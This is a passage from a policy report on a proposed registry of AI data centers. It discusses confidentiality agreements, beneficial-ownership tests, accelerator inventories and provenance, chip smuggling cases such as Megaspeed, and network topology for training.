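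These nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) are common. Type Investigations (2026) reported that a resident of northwest Louisiana asked her mayor and several state legislators about a rumored data center and got no answer because all of them had signed one. In February 2026 the governor announced that Amazon would build a $12 billion data center there, with multiple campuses in Shreveport and Bossier Parish. A registry would need an entry for each campus, even if they were announced as one project. In Virginia, Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby found NDAs in 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center, according to the AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development*. Michigan Public describes the 31 as projects rather than localities.

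Companies give various reasons for the secrecy. Stacie McDonald, whose firm helps developers communicate with residents, told Saxena that NDAs stop competing towns from learning which properties a developer is considering. Developers also want to protect their financing, engineering plans and possible tenants' names. Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, mainly cited securities law. News of a new campus could move a listed company's share price, and an NDA protects local officials from accidentally breaking insider-trading rules. Cummins admitted that the practice "just feels sneaky to people". Louisiana's economic development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, argued that companies would tell officials less without the agreements.

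West Feliciana Parish got its data center even though its president, Kenny Havard, refused to use NDAs, so NDAs are not indispensable. Most of the companies' reasons for secrecy concern rival towns, competitors and traders, and would not apply to a federal registry that kept the plans confidential. Cummins's point does apply to registry staff, who would know about unannounced campuses and would need the same limits on trading shares. Planned entries would also have to stay out of the public part of the registry until the company announced them.

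Some of the largest builders have promised to stop using NDAs with local governments. Microsoft did so in March 2026 and Amazon in October. OpenAI made a similar pledge in the week of the midterm elections, with an exception for some confidential business information. These promises do not always cover partners and contractors. Saxena points to an OpenAI project in Wisconsin whose partners signed two confidentiality agreements with a state agency.

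An NDA that binds a county official could stop the county from confirming what an operator declared, though the operator could still file. Warner's bill would void any confidentiality term that prevents a party from giving the government information the bill requires. Companies could still keep other facts secret, and the bill does not list a site's address among the required items, so a cautious county clerk might still decline to confirm an address.

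Landsman's bill would stop courts from enforcing NDAs about data center construction against officials who held elected office when the agreement was made. Unelected staff at a state development agency would still be bound. LaMonica McIver's *AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would go further by barring developers from using NDAs that concern government entities or public resources. It would also require public notice of a planned site, including a sign on the land. Both bills, like the GRID Act, are only proposals.

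States have moved a little faster. In August 2026, Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania banned data center NDAs at the agencies he oversees. Lawmakers in more than a dozen states had introduced bills against them by then, but business groups opposed the bills. *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026) found that only Delaware's legislature had passed a data center transparency measure.

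## Ownership and foreign control

A deed may name only a shell company, but a regulator wants to know who could sell the site, evict a tenant or let a foreign government's engineers inside. The regulator therefore needs a list of the companies above the shell company in the ownership chain and a legal test for which of them count as owners.

### What the operator would file

The operator would list itself and the legal owners of the land, the building and the accelerators. It would give the registered name, state or country of incorporation and registration number of each, because project companies often have nearly identical names.

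The operator would then name each company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, and attach a chart of every company in between, with the percentage held at each step. The chart is more useful than the names because officials can use it to apply any ownership test they choose. If the operator filed only its conclusion, officials would have to trust its calculations.

The operator would name any lender that gains some control through a loan, and describe the lender's rights. Most loans don't give lenders control, but a lender may have the right to veto a sale, replace the operator or seize equipment after a missed payment. In 2023 CoreWeave, a company that rents out accelerators, borrowed $2.3 billion with its Nvidia chips as collateral. American lenders usually register their claims on equipment with a state office, so registry staff could check some of this information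 themselves.

The last item is the country where the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain, has its headquarters.

The strictest model for declaring foreign investment is a set of conditions that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in January 2025 for approved data centers abroad. The conditions came with the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has since rescinded. Operators had to report every stake or debt held by a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The only exception was for operators listed on an allied country's stock exchange, which could leave out investments below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower. For a company worth $3 billion, the limit would be $1 million, or about 0.03 percent of the company. No listed company knows its shareholders in that much detail. American securities law requires investors to identify themselves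 when their stake reaches 5 percent, which is a more realistic threshold.

### Tests for ownership and control

Most ownership laws start with a share threshold, often 25 percent. The US Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 counts anyone with at least 25 percent, while Britain's company register counts anyone with more than 25 percent. If four partners each own a quarter of a company, all four meet the American share threshold but none meets the British one.

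An investor can stay below the ownership threshold by holding 24 percent, so both laws also cover control by other means, such as the power to appoint most of the board. This brings in more people but is harder to apply, since control may rest on a private agreement that no outsider has read.

American export controls use a different threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that suppliers may not ship to without a license. Under its Affiliates Rule, published on September 30, 2025, the restrictions would also apply to any company in which listed owners together hold 50 percent or more. If one listed company held 30 percent and another held 25 percent, the restrictions would apply because their combined share is 55 percent. BIS suspended the rule in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for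 Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) ties the extension to the trade truce with China. The Treasury's similar 50 percent rule for sanctioned people and companies is in force.

BIS also looks at where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. Exporters need a license to send advanced accelerators to a company whose ultimate parent is in China, even if the company itself is in Singapore, for example. BIS introduced this test in November 2023 and has since confirmed that it still enforces it, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026). Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license, but Morrison Foerster explains that customers with an American ultimate parent are excluded if the exporter reports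 the transaction. Companies therefore have a reason to claim an American parent as well as to hide a Chinese one.

Suppose that an investor, X, owns 60 percent of company A, and A owns 40 percent of a data center company. Multiplying the two gives

0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24

so X has 24 percent, just under a 25 percent threshold. But X can outvote everyone else at A and decide how A votes its shares. A rule that treats A as controlled by X gives X the full 40 percent.

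| Test | Result for X | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent, multiplying along the chain | 24 percent, not named | Part of EU rules that apply from July 2027 |
| 25 percent, counting a controlled company's stake in full | 40 percent, named | In force in Britain |
| Control by other means | Named if A can direct the data center company | In force in Britain; in US law only for companies formed abroad |
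| Listed owners' combined 50 percent | If X is listed, A is restricted; the data center company is not, unless other listed owners hold 10 percent | Export rule suspended; Treasury sanctions rule in force |
| Ultimate parent's headquarters | X's country counts if X is a company and A controls the data center company | In force for exports of accelerators |

Multiplying the stakes understates X's control more as the chain gets longer. With three links of 60 percent each, X controls every company in the chain but has a calculated share of only 21.6 percent. Counting the stake in full also has a weakness, because if X cuts its holding in A from 60 to 49 percent and a friend buys the 11 percent it sells, X's counted share of the data center company can fall from 40 percent to zero. The EU rules multiply but add a separate test for people who control a company in the middle of the chain, so they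 would name X in the original example. A compute registry would benefit from including the same test and asking about agreements between shareholders to vote together.

### Meta's Hyperion campus

The tests give different results for Hyperion, an AI campus that Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta announced a joint venture to own the campus. Funds managed by Blue Owl, a New York investment firm, took 80 percent and Meta kept 20 percent. The venture's budget of about $27 billion covers the buildings and their long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, but not the accelerators, which Meta would presumably buy itself.

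Meta contributed the land and the unfinished buildings, manages construction and the property, and rents the whole campus back. Its first leases last four years, with options to extend. If it leaves within the first 16 years, it may have to compensate the venture for a fall in the campus's value. Most of the money on Blue Owl's side came from bonds issued by a company called Beignet Investor, and the bond manager Pimco bought about $18 billion of them.

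| Question in the declaration | Answer for Hyperion |
|---|---|
| Legal owner of the land and buildings | The joint venture |
| Owner of the accelerators | Meta, presumably |
| Operator | Meta |
| Owner of at least 25 percent of the venture | Blue Owl's funds |
| Control by other means | Blue Owl, which manages the funds; arguably Meta, through its contracts |
| Listed owners' combined 50 percent | No known listed owners |
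| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | New York, if Blue Owl counts as the parent |

A register that listed only owners with stakes above 25 percent would name some investment funds as Hyperion's owners and omit Meta, whose engineers will decide what the machines compute. Meta also keeps the venture off its balance sheet, saying that it does not direct the activities that matter most to the venture's finances. A regulator could not infer from this accounting treatment, even if it is sound, who has day-to-day control of the campus.

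Finding a person at the top of the ownership chain is no easier. If stakes are multiplied along the chain, an investor would need 31.25 percent of Blue Owl's funds to reach 25 percent of the venture, and large funds seldom have an investor with that large a share. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of Meta's shares but has most of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each, so a test would identify him only if it counted votes rather than shares.

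The bondholders would probably not count as owners under any of these tests, but they could end up controlling the 80 percent stake if Beignet defaulted. This is why the registry would ask about lenders separately.

### American rules on foreign control

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, can review a deal that gives a foreigner control of an American business. It defines control as the power to decide important matters, whether through shares, board seats or a contract. When it measures a foreign government's indirect stake, it treats a holding of half or more in a company as full ownership, the same approach that gives X 40 percent.

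However, CFIUS reviews deals and keeps no register of who owns what. Most filings are voluntary, and a foreign company that builds a new data center generally has nothing to file because it buys no American business, unless the land is near a military base or another sensitive place. Even then, CFIUS may not hear of the purchase. In June 2022 MineOne, a company majority-owned by Chinese nationals, bought land within a mile of a nuclear missile base in Wyoming and installed machines to mine cryptocurrency. It did not notify CFIUS, which learned of the purchase from a tip. In May 2024 President Biden ordered MineOne to sell the land. A registry with an entry for each large site could have shown the address and owners much sooner, provided that MineOne declared them truthfully and that the registry covered cryptocurrency machines, which are not accelerators.

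The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has a more useful model. In January 2026 it adopted rules under which holders of many FCC licenses must certify whether a "foreign adversary" owns, controls or can direct them. The term covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and the Maduro government of Venezuela. A company that answers yes must also disclose stakes of 5 percent or more. The filing duty was to begin only after the paperwork clearance required for federal surveys. The rules do not cover operators without an FCC license, but the design would suit a compute registry. Most operators would answer one question, and only the few that answer yes would file details. A dishonest operator can answer no, but it then risks its license, and a false statement is easier to prove than a hidden scheme of control.

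### The dispute over Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia accelerators, passed the ownership tests on paper. In October 2025 Nvidia told reporters that its compliance team had found Megaspeed to be owned and run from outside China, "with no China shareholders", according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). This matches the Singapore filings. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) reports that Swiftdata, a Singapore company incorporated in October 2023, owns all of Megaspeed.

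Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the Singapore arm of the Chinese gaming company 7Road. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, describes two sales of the company. 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands firm controlled by Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang, who was Megaspeed's managing director for part of 2023. In November 2023, that firm sold it to a shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean. Four days later, Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner.

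The New York Times then looked for Tan at the shell's address, an accounting firm where nobody knew how to reach him. A manager at Megaspeed said that Tan was never in the office and that most of the company's directors were based in China. In *The Megaspeed Mystery*, Cheong and Lim (2025) traced another of Tan's companies to a co-working space that had no record of it.

Megaspeed has not explained where the money for its Nvidia chips came from. Thairath Online reports that the company held $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023 and had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of the chips by November 2025, about 800 times as much. Customers or lenders could have supplied the difference, and either might have gained some control over the company by doing so.

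The New York Times lists China's central government and several local governments among the owners of 7Road, but doesn't give their stakes. Senator Cotton's office went further in an October 2025 letter and called 7Road "Chinese government-owned". The corporate records in Ganguly (2026), *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, connect the company to past Chinese state investment, which is weaker evidence than a current stake. None of this proves that a Chinese company or government controls Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

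American officials have not publicly settled the question either. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that their inquiry began in 2024 and has covered the ownership structure for more than a year. Nvidia says it chose to stop selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026), four months before it vouched for the shareholders. On November 23, 2026, BIS filed a rule putting Megaspeed and six other companies, including Swiftdata, on the Entity List. BIS cited a risk that they would divert chips but did not state in the rule that any diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Because the Affiliates Rule was suspended, BIS had to name each company it wanted to restrict, and a subsidiary formed the next day would not automatically be covered.

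A declaration limited to current owners would have revealed little beyond Tan's name. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) expected a draft BIS rule, withdrawn in March 2026, to subject even small buyers to checks on their business record before October 2022, their source of funds and their ultimate beneficial owners. Megaspeed existed before 2022 but reported no revenue for 2023, so the first two checks would have raised doubts at once. A registry could ask operators for every owner in the past five years and the source of the money used to buy their accelerators.

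The same problem exists inside the United States. Most of Megaspeed's chips came from Aivres, a California company that the data firm WireScreen identifies as a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company on the Entity List. Legal experts told The New York Times that Aivres could buy Nvidia chips freely because it is in California. *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (Haslam, November 2026) describes two such buyers, one of which changed its name after its Chinese parent was blacklisted. A declaration that gave only each company's place of incorporation would list both as Californian and would not show their Chinese ownership.

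### How accurate ownership registers are

Britain has published the beneficial owners of its companies since 2016, but the early data was poor. In 2018 Global Witness, an anti-corruption group, found about 4,000 listed owners under two years old, including one who had not been born yet. Many of these were surely typing errors that simple software could have caught. But Companies House, the agency that keeps the register, had little power to question what companies filed until March 2024. The first person successfully prosecuted for filing false information with the agency was Kevin Brewer, a businessman who had registered companies in politicians' names to show how easy it was to do so.

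Britain started requiring directors and beneficial owners to verify their identity in November 2025 and gave existing companies a year to comply. This should remove toddlers and invented people from the register. Verification would not have helped with Megaspeed, because Tan is a real person and an identity check does not establish whether he holds the shares for someone else.

A separate British register, of foreign companies that own land, is closer to what a compute registry would need. *Catch Me If You Can* (Advani, Poux, Powell-Smith and Summers, 2023) found that the British register gave the public no usable information on the beneficial owner for 71 percent of properties held through foreign shell companies. Most of the failures came from gaps in the law, especially for trusts. A compute registry's drafters could avoid those gaps by requiring operators to name the people behind a trust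 as well as the trustee, which would be easier than detecting false declarations.

The United States has no comparable register of its own companies. The Corporate Transparency Act would have created one, closed to the public, and companies began filing in January 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a state still have to report, and they can leave out American owners. The act had already exempted listed companies, large businesses with an office and more than 20 employees, and many of their subsidiaries, so the change matters less to a compute registry than it seems. The register would have been most useful for small companies that hold land or a batch of accelerators. Officials now have no federal record to compare with an operator's answers about these companies, so the compute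 registry would have to collect the information itself.

A compute registry could check ownership more thoroughly than Companies House, which holds records on more than five million companies. With a few dozen operators, or even a few hundred, the registry's staff could read each ownership chart, look up the companies in foreign registers and telephone the people named.

### Privacy and burden

Opponents of ownership registers argue that lawful investors should not have to appear on a government list, and that publication exposes wealthy people to fraud and kidnapping. In November 2022 the European Union's highest court accepted much of this argument and struck down the rule that gave the general public access to beneficial owners' details. A compute registry could address these concerns by publishing the names of companies and showing the names of individuals only to officials. The argument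 that the government should not collect the names at all has been less successful in court. In December 2025 a US federal appeals court upheld the Corporate Transparency Act against a challenge that relied partly on the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches.

The objection that ownership reporting is a burden was strongest against the Corporate Transparency Act because it covered more than 30 million businesses, most of them tiny. The Treasury had estimated that a first report would cost about $85 for a simple company and $2,600 for a complicated one. Even the higher figure is tiny compared with the price of a single server full of accelerators. Since 2018, banks have also had to ask most corporate customers to identify the same owners, those holding 25 percent or more.

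Investment funds have a better case for not giving operators their investors' names. A fund may have hundreds of investors, some of which invested on the condition that it kept their names private, and an operator that only rents from the fund has no right to see the list. The registry could let the fund's manager file directly, naming itself, any investor above the threshold and any foreign government with a stake. British law has a tougher remedy for owners that refuse to answer. A company can send a formal notice to anyone it believes to be a beneficial owner and, if that person doesn't answer, freeze their shares, which stops them from voting or selling the shares or collecting dividends.

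## Accelerator inventory and provenance

A regulator would use the inventory to work out how much computing a site can do. Operators already keep lists of their machines for insurance, repairs and tax, so they could fill in most of the inventory quickly. The harder parts are agreeing on what to count and establishing where each accelerator came from.

### The fields of an entry

One entry could cover a batch of accelerators of the same model that arrived together and went into the same hall.

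| Field | Example | Use to a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Nvidia H100, server version | Speed and power of each unit |
| **Quantity** | 4,096 | Total computing power |
| **Serial numbers** | Attached file | Finding one unit in two declarations |
| **Date received** | March 12, 2026 | Matching the supplier's delivery records |
| **Supplier** | The company that issued the invoice | Tracing the batch back |
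| **Owner** | A finance company | Knowing who could sell or remove the machines |
| **Hall** | Hall 3 | Knowing where to look |
| **Status** | 4,020 installed, 52 spare, 24 under repair, none retired | Separating working capacity from stock |
| **Export license** | None, delivered inside the United States | Checking machines that crossed a border |

Registry staff could use the model and quantity of accelerators to calculate computing power at any numerical precision. The operator would not have to choose between 8 and 16 bits, a choice the 2024 proposal left open.

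The form would need to define what counts as one accelerator. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators each contain two pieces of silicon in one package. In 2025 Nvidia announced that it would count each piece as a GPU in its next generation, which would have doubled the number of GPUs in a rack without adding hardware. It later went back to counting packages. A registry should also count packages, since those are what a technician can remove and replace.

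The license field would usually be blank for an American site, but it would matter if the operator later sold old machines abroad. Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, an overseas data center may need a license when it starts supplying large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement applies to whoever has the chips then, even if they took no part in the original sale.

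### Totals and serial numbers

An operator with 100,000 H100s could declare the total in one line or list every serial number. Monitoring software can read the serial number of each working Nvidia module, and at 100 characters a row the full list would be a file of about 10 megabytes, small enough to e-mail. Units in boxes or on a repair bench would take longer to list, because someone would have to scan their labels.

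A count of accelerators by model is enough to estimate computing power, and it is easy to keep accurate. But if two operators each declared the same 4,000 leased accelerators, the totals would not show that the chips had been counted twice. Officials also could not tell whether a chip seized from a smuggler had once been at a declared site. Serial numbers would allow both checks but would make the database more sensitive. Anyone who stole it and had a supplier's sales records could work out who bought which chips.

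As a compromise, operators could file totals for each batch and keep the serial numbers themselves, but a dishonest operator could rewrite its list before an inspector arrived. To make such changes detectable, operators could also file a cryptographic hash of the list, a short string calculated from the file that changes if anyone edits even one digit. Officials could then confirm that the list they saw was the same as on the filing date. They could not use the hash to search for duplicates across sites, so the registry would still need the full list for leased machines, which are the most likely to appear twice.

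### The record required of validated end users

The export program for validated end users includes a basic inventory of what foreign data centers vetted in advance by American agencies have received. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, as it stood in November 2024, each approved data center had to report by January 15 and July 15 each year. The report gave its current inventory of items received under the program, the dates they arrived and who received them. It also covered the data center's customers and how they used the computing power.

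The rule did not require serial numbers, halls or the machines' condition. It also left out accelerators that the data center had obtained in other ways, so BIS could not have calculated a site's full capacity from the report. The first report covered January 1 through June 30 and the second covered "June 30 to December 31", so a delivery on June 30 belonged in both.

Suppliers provided a second set of figures. Exporters had to send the data center a written list of each shipment's contents on an agreed schedule, and both had to keep the lists for officials to review. Companies that reexported chips to the site also reported to BIS, which wrote in its Federal Register explanation that they must name any intermediate consignees, the companies that handle goods on the way to the buyer. The regulation printed a few pages later omits this requirement, which is unfortunate because these intermediaries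 are well placed to divert a shipment.

The twice-yearly record may no longer be required. Gayed (2026), in the investor newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, writes that the November 2026 rule removed the whole framework for data centers. But in its summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security mentions rescinding only the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion Rule, and the record is older than those.

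### The stock equation

A list of machines on one date doesn't show whether any have disappeared since the last one. For that, the registry would need the movements in between:

closing stock = opening stock + receipts − transfers out − scrapped units

Receipts include purchases, leased machines and warranty replacements. Transfers out include sales, moves to other sites and failed units sent back to the supplier. Operators should balance receipts against transfers separately for each model, because an extra older chip could offset a missing H100 in a combined total.

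Suppose a site starts January with 50,000 H100s. By the end of June its purchasing records show 6,000 new units and 1,500 warranty replacements. It has moved 2,000 units to another site, returned 1,600 failed ones and scrapped 40 that were out of warranty. It should have

50,000 + 7,500 − 3,600 − 40 = 53,860

but staff count only 53,380, which is 480 fewer. Three ordinary mistakes explain the difference:

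- The supplier invoiced 64 servers, with eight accelerators each, on June 29, but the truck arrived on July 2. The records include 512 units that were not yet there.
- Staff forgot to count 96 failed units in a locked repair cage.
- The site has 16 leased servers, with 128 accelerators, that never went through the purchasing department. Staff counted them, but they are missing from the records.

Correcting the records gives 53,860 − 512 + 128 = 53,476. Correcting the count gives 53,380 + 96 = 53,476, so the two now agree.

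The operator should file each correction, because errors can offset each other in a net figure. Here, errors affecting 736 accelerators produced a net difference of 480. With slightly different numbers, the books would have balanced despite errors in three places.

Replacing a failed H100 with another under warranty leaves the total unchanged but makes the list of serial numbers out of date. If the supplier has run out of H100s and sends a newer model, the totals for both models change too.

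### How often accelerators fail

The number of returns in this example is plausible, judging by Meta's published failure figures. Its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models covers 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, during which the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times. Meta attributed 148 stops to faulty GPUs and another 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory, which is part of the same module.

A rate of 148 faults in 54 days would give about 1,000 faults a year, or 6 percent of the accelerators, and 9 percent if memory faults are included. These figures only roughly indicate how many units an operator replaces, because some accelerators work again after a restart, while others fail without stopping a training run and would not appear in Meta's count.

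Failure rates also differ between clusters. In another 2024 paper, Meta compared two research clusters built with an older Nvidia accelerator, the A100. Counting all hardware failures, one had about 6.5 per thousand server-days and the other about 2.3. The Llama 3 run had 3.8 interruptions per thousand server-days, including some caused by software. A regulator that expected the same failure rate at every site would question honest operators.

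Many servers go out of service without leaving the building. While training its OPT-175B model on 992 A100s in 2021 and 2022, Meta took more than 100 servers out of service over two months because of hardware failures. Many such servers return after repair, so the inventory needs a status for servers under repair.

At annual failure rates of 6 to 9 percent, a site with 50,000 accelerators would have between 1,500 and 2,250 failures in six months. An operator that reported 5,000 would need to explain the excess. But an operator that sold 500 accelerators to a smuggler and recorded them as failed could easily stay within the range. Officials would need the supplier's records of returned units to detect the false entries.

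### From the chip designer to the operator

An accelerator's provenance is the record of where it came from and who has held it. For a typical Nvidia accelerator, several companies create parts of that record.

| Step | What happens | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| **Designer and chip factory** | Nvidia designs the chip and a factory such as TSMC's in Taiwan makes it | Orders, production lot numbers, test results |
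| **Module assembly** | Contractors mount the chip on a module, which gets a serial number | Assembly records, Nvidia's invoice and packing list |
| **Server maker** | A company such as Dell or Supermicro puts eight modules in a server | Build record linking the modules' serial numbers to the server's |
| **Distributor** | A reseller buys servers and sells them on | Orders, invoices, delivery notes, customs and export filings |
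| **Operator** | Staff unpack, test and install the machines | Signed delivery note, asset register, software readings |
| **Return, resale or disposal** | The machines leave the site | Return authorization, bill of sale, certificate of destruction |

The server maker's build record is the most useful of these records for tracing a chip. Nvidia knows which accelerator modules it sold to the server maker, and the operator knows which servers arrived, but only the build record shows which modules went into which servers. Distributors' records are the least reliable for tracing because their invoices may identify a server without listing its modules. Someone could remove the modules, sell them separately and deliver the server with the correct serial number.

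Governments have concentrated on the two ends of the supply chain. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out how chip factories should vet new customers and report transactions with newer ones, to stop Chinese companies from ordering AI chips through front companies. The November 2026 rule tightened these checks. McGuire (2026) writes in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, that officials had not been fully enforcing the earlier restrictions.

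Exporters that use the November rule's exemption for American-owned customers in five countries, including Brazil, must report the transactions. Monthly reports were due to begin on December 1, according to Gayed. BIS will therefore receive regular figures on accelerators going to an American company's site in Brazil, but not on those going to the same company's sites in Texas.

A domestic registry could have the operator name its direct supplier for each batch and keep the invoice and delivery note, and would not need to collect every document in the table. If something looked wrong, officials could ask that supplier where it got the machines, and continue up the chain. This would be slow for a batch that had passed through four resellers, but few large operators buy that way. For second-hand machines, the operator should also have to name the previous site, since the original invoice may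 be years old and in another company's files.

### Companies that design their own accelerators

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium accelerators change hands fewer times than accelerators sold on the open market. Google designs the TPU with partners such as Broadcom, TSMC makes the chips, and contractors build the servers. Most then go to Google's data centers without passing through a distributor or being sold to an outside operator. Amazon does much the same with Trainium. When either company moves machines between sites, the only record may be an entry in its own system.

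A regulator could ask Nvidia how many H100s it sold to a given customer, but Google is both the designer and the customer for its TPUs, so an outsider has fewer independent figures to compare with its declaration. The best alternatives are invoices from Broadcom and the server contractors, which are paid for each unit, and American customs records for machines built abroad. The form's supplier field should ask for the company that delivered the finished machines, because an answer of "own design" would not help a regulator check the count.

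Google's TPUs now also go to outside customers. In December 2025 Broadcom disclosed $21 billion in orders from Anthropic for racks of TPUs. Those sales produce ordinary invoices, so the registry could treat the TPUs like any other purchased accelerators. Amazon still keeps Trainium mainly for its own sites, where customers such as Anthropic rent it.

Standard forms would also need a field for the peak speed of accelerators that a company designs for itself. Google and Amazon publish this figure for the chips they rent out, but a company need not publish anything about a chip it uses only internally.

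### How many accelerators smugglers have diverted

Nobody has a reliable count of the accelerators smuggled into China. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand there in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If they were all H100s, 140,000 would exceed the threshold of 10^20 operations per second that BIS proposed for a single cluster, and 10,000 would reach a tenth of it.

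Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that this was the first time he had acknowledged that his company's advanced chips were smuggled to China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. He blamed a global supply chain with many tiers (Cirrone, 2026, *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China*).

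The testimony did little to narrow the estimates. McGuire writes that senators repeatedly asked how many chips went to Singapore-based Megaspeed, and that Huang's answers were "evasive and noncommittal". Huang said he probably learned of possible smuggling around 2025, and that he could not be held accountable for the companies his customers sold chips to. He may be right about his legal duties, but because customers resell chips, Nvidia's own sales records cannot show where its accelerators are now.

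Some Nvidia chips can be exported to China legally, so counting the chips there would not show how many were smuggled. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, BIS considers licenses for the H200 and similar chips case by case. The exporter must certify, among other things, that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested them. An H200 in China with a license and a test record may be lawful, but one without them is probably contraband.

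### Which cases an inventory could have exposed

In a Texas smuggling case that the Justice Department announced in December 2025, Alan Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty over exports and attempted exports of Nvidia H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million. At about $30,000 each, that would be a little over 5,000 accelerators. In a related case, prosecutors said that buyers had claimed the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries where exports needed no license, and that workers in American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan".

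No operator would have declared those accelerators, because they never reached a data center. A registry could have helped only if suppliers also reported their sales. Officials would then have seen several thousand accelerators sold to American customers and no site that had received them. That would have been a reason to ask questions but not proof of a crime, since thousands of accelerators also go to universities and small companies whose holdings fall below any likely reporting threshold.

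An earlier Florida case was smaller and even further removed from any declaring site. In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people with sending 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand, using a Tampa company that claimed to be in real estate. An order of 400 older accelerators is too small to stand out in national sales figures, so a tip or a customs inspection would be much more likely to uncover it.

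Serial numbers are central to a much larger case, in which federal prosecutors in New York in March 2026 charged three people connected with Supermicro, including one of its founders, with diverting servers to China. The prosecutors alleged that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. The group allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to deceive auditors.

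An American registry would not have covered that warehouse. If the country where it stood had required an inventory, the buyer could have declared the missing servers as present, and an inspector who read the labels might have believed it. Serial numbers read by software would have been much harder to fake, because a dummy server has no working accelerators to read them from. This is a good reason to have operators collect serial numbers electronically wherever the machines are running.

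Megaspeed's sites were also abroad. After Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, Megaspeed continued to receive accelerators from other Nvidia customers, possibly including Aivres, according to McGuire. An inventory that listed suppliers would have shown those deliveries if a government with authority over the sites had required it and Megaspeed had answered truthfully. McGuire wants investigators to ask Nvidia and all its customers how many chips went to which data centers. That would reconstruct much of the information that supplier and inventory records would contain.

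Chinese companies can also use American accelerators that never leave their declared site. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, opens the hearing by citing reports that Chinese developers were renting advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. An inventory of such a site could be entirely correct without showing officials who was using the machines.

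## Network topology

An inventory gives the number of accelerators at a site, but not how many of them can work on the same task. Suppose an operator has 72,000 accelerators in 1,000 racks. If a fast network joins the racks, a developer can use all 72,000 to train one very large model. If each rack has only an ordinary internet connection, the racks are in effect 1,000 separate machines, which can run finished models for users but are little use for conventional training.

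### Why training needs fast links

Developers usually train a model using data parallelism, in which many copies of the model train at once, each on a different part of the data. At every step, each copy computes how the model's weights should change, and the accelerators average those changes before starting the next step. A large model doesn't fit on one accelerator, so developers also split each copy across many accelerators, which exchange intermediate results throughout the step. A single slow link between accelerators can therefore delay all of them.

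Serving users is different because copies of a model can answer separate requests without exchanging data with each other, so they can run in separate racks or separate countries.

The more accelerators join a training run, the more data has to move between them each second, as Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains. In 2017 Google researchers trained the first Transformer, the design behind today's language models, on eight GPUs. Meta's Llama 3 run used about 2,000 times as many.

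### From the rack to long-distance fiber

Microsoft designed its Fairwater data centers for AI, and their network has three layers. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives the speeds within a site. Scott Guthrie, who runs the company's cloud business, gave the long-distance figure in a talk quoted in *multicluster training*, a set of online notes.

| Layer | What it joins | Speed |
|---|---|---|
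| **Within a rack** | Up to 72 Nvidia Blackwell accelerators | 7,200 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) each way, per accelerator |
| **Between racks** | Up to hundreds of thousands of accelerators at one site | 800 Gbit/s per accelerator |
| **Between sites** | Fairwater sites and other Microsoft data centers | Up to 400,000 Gbit/s, shared |

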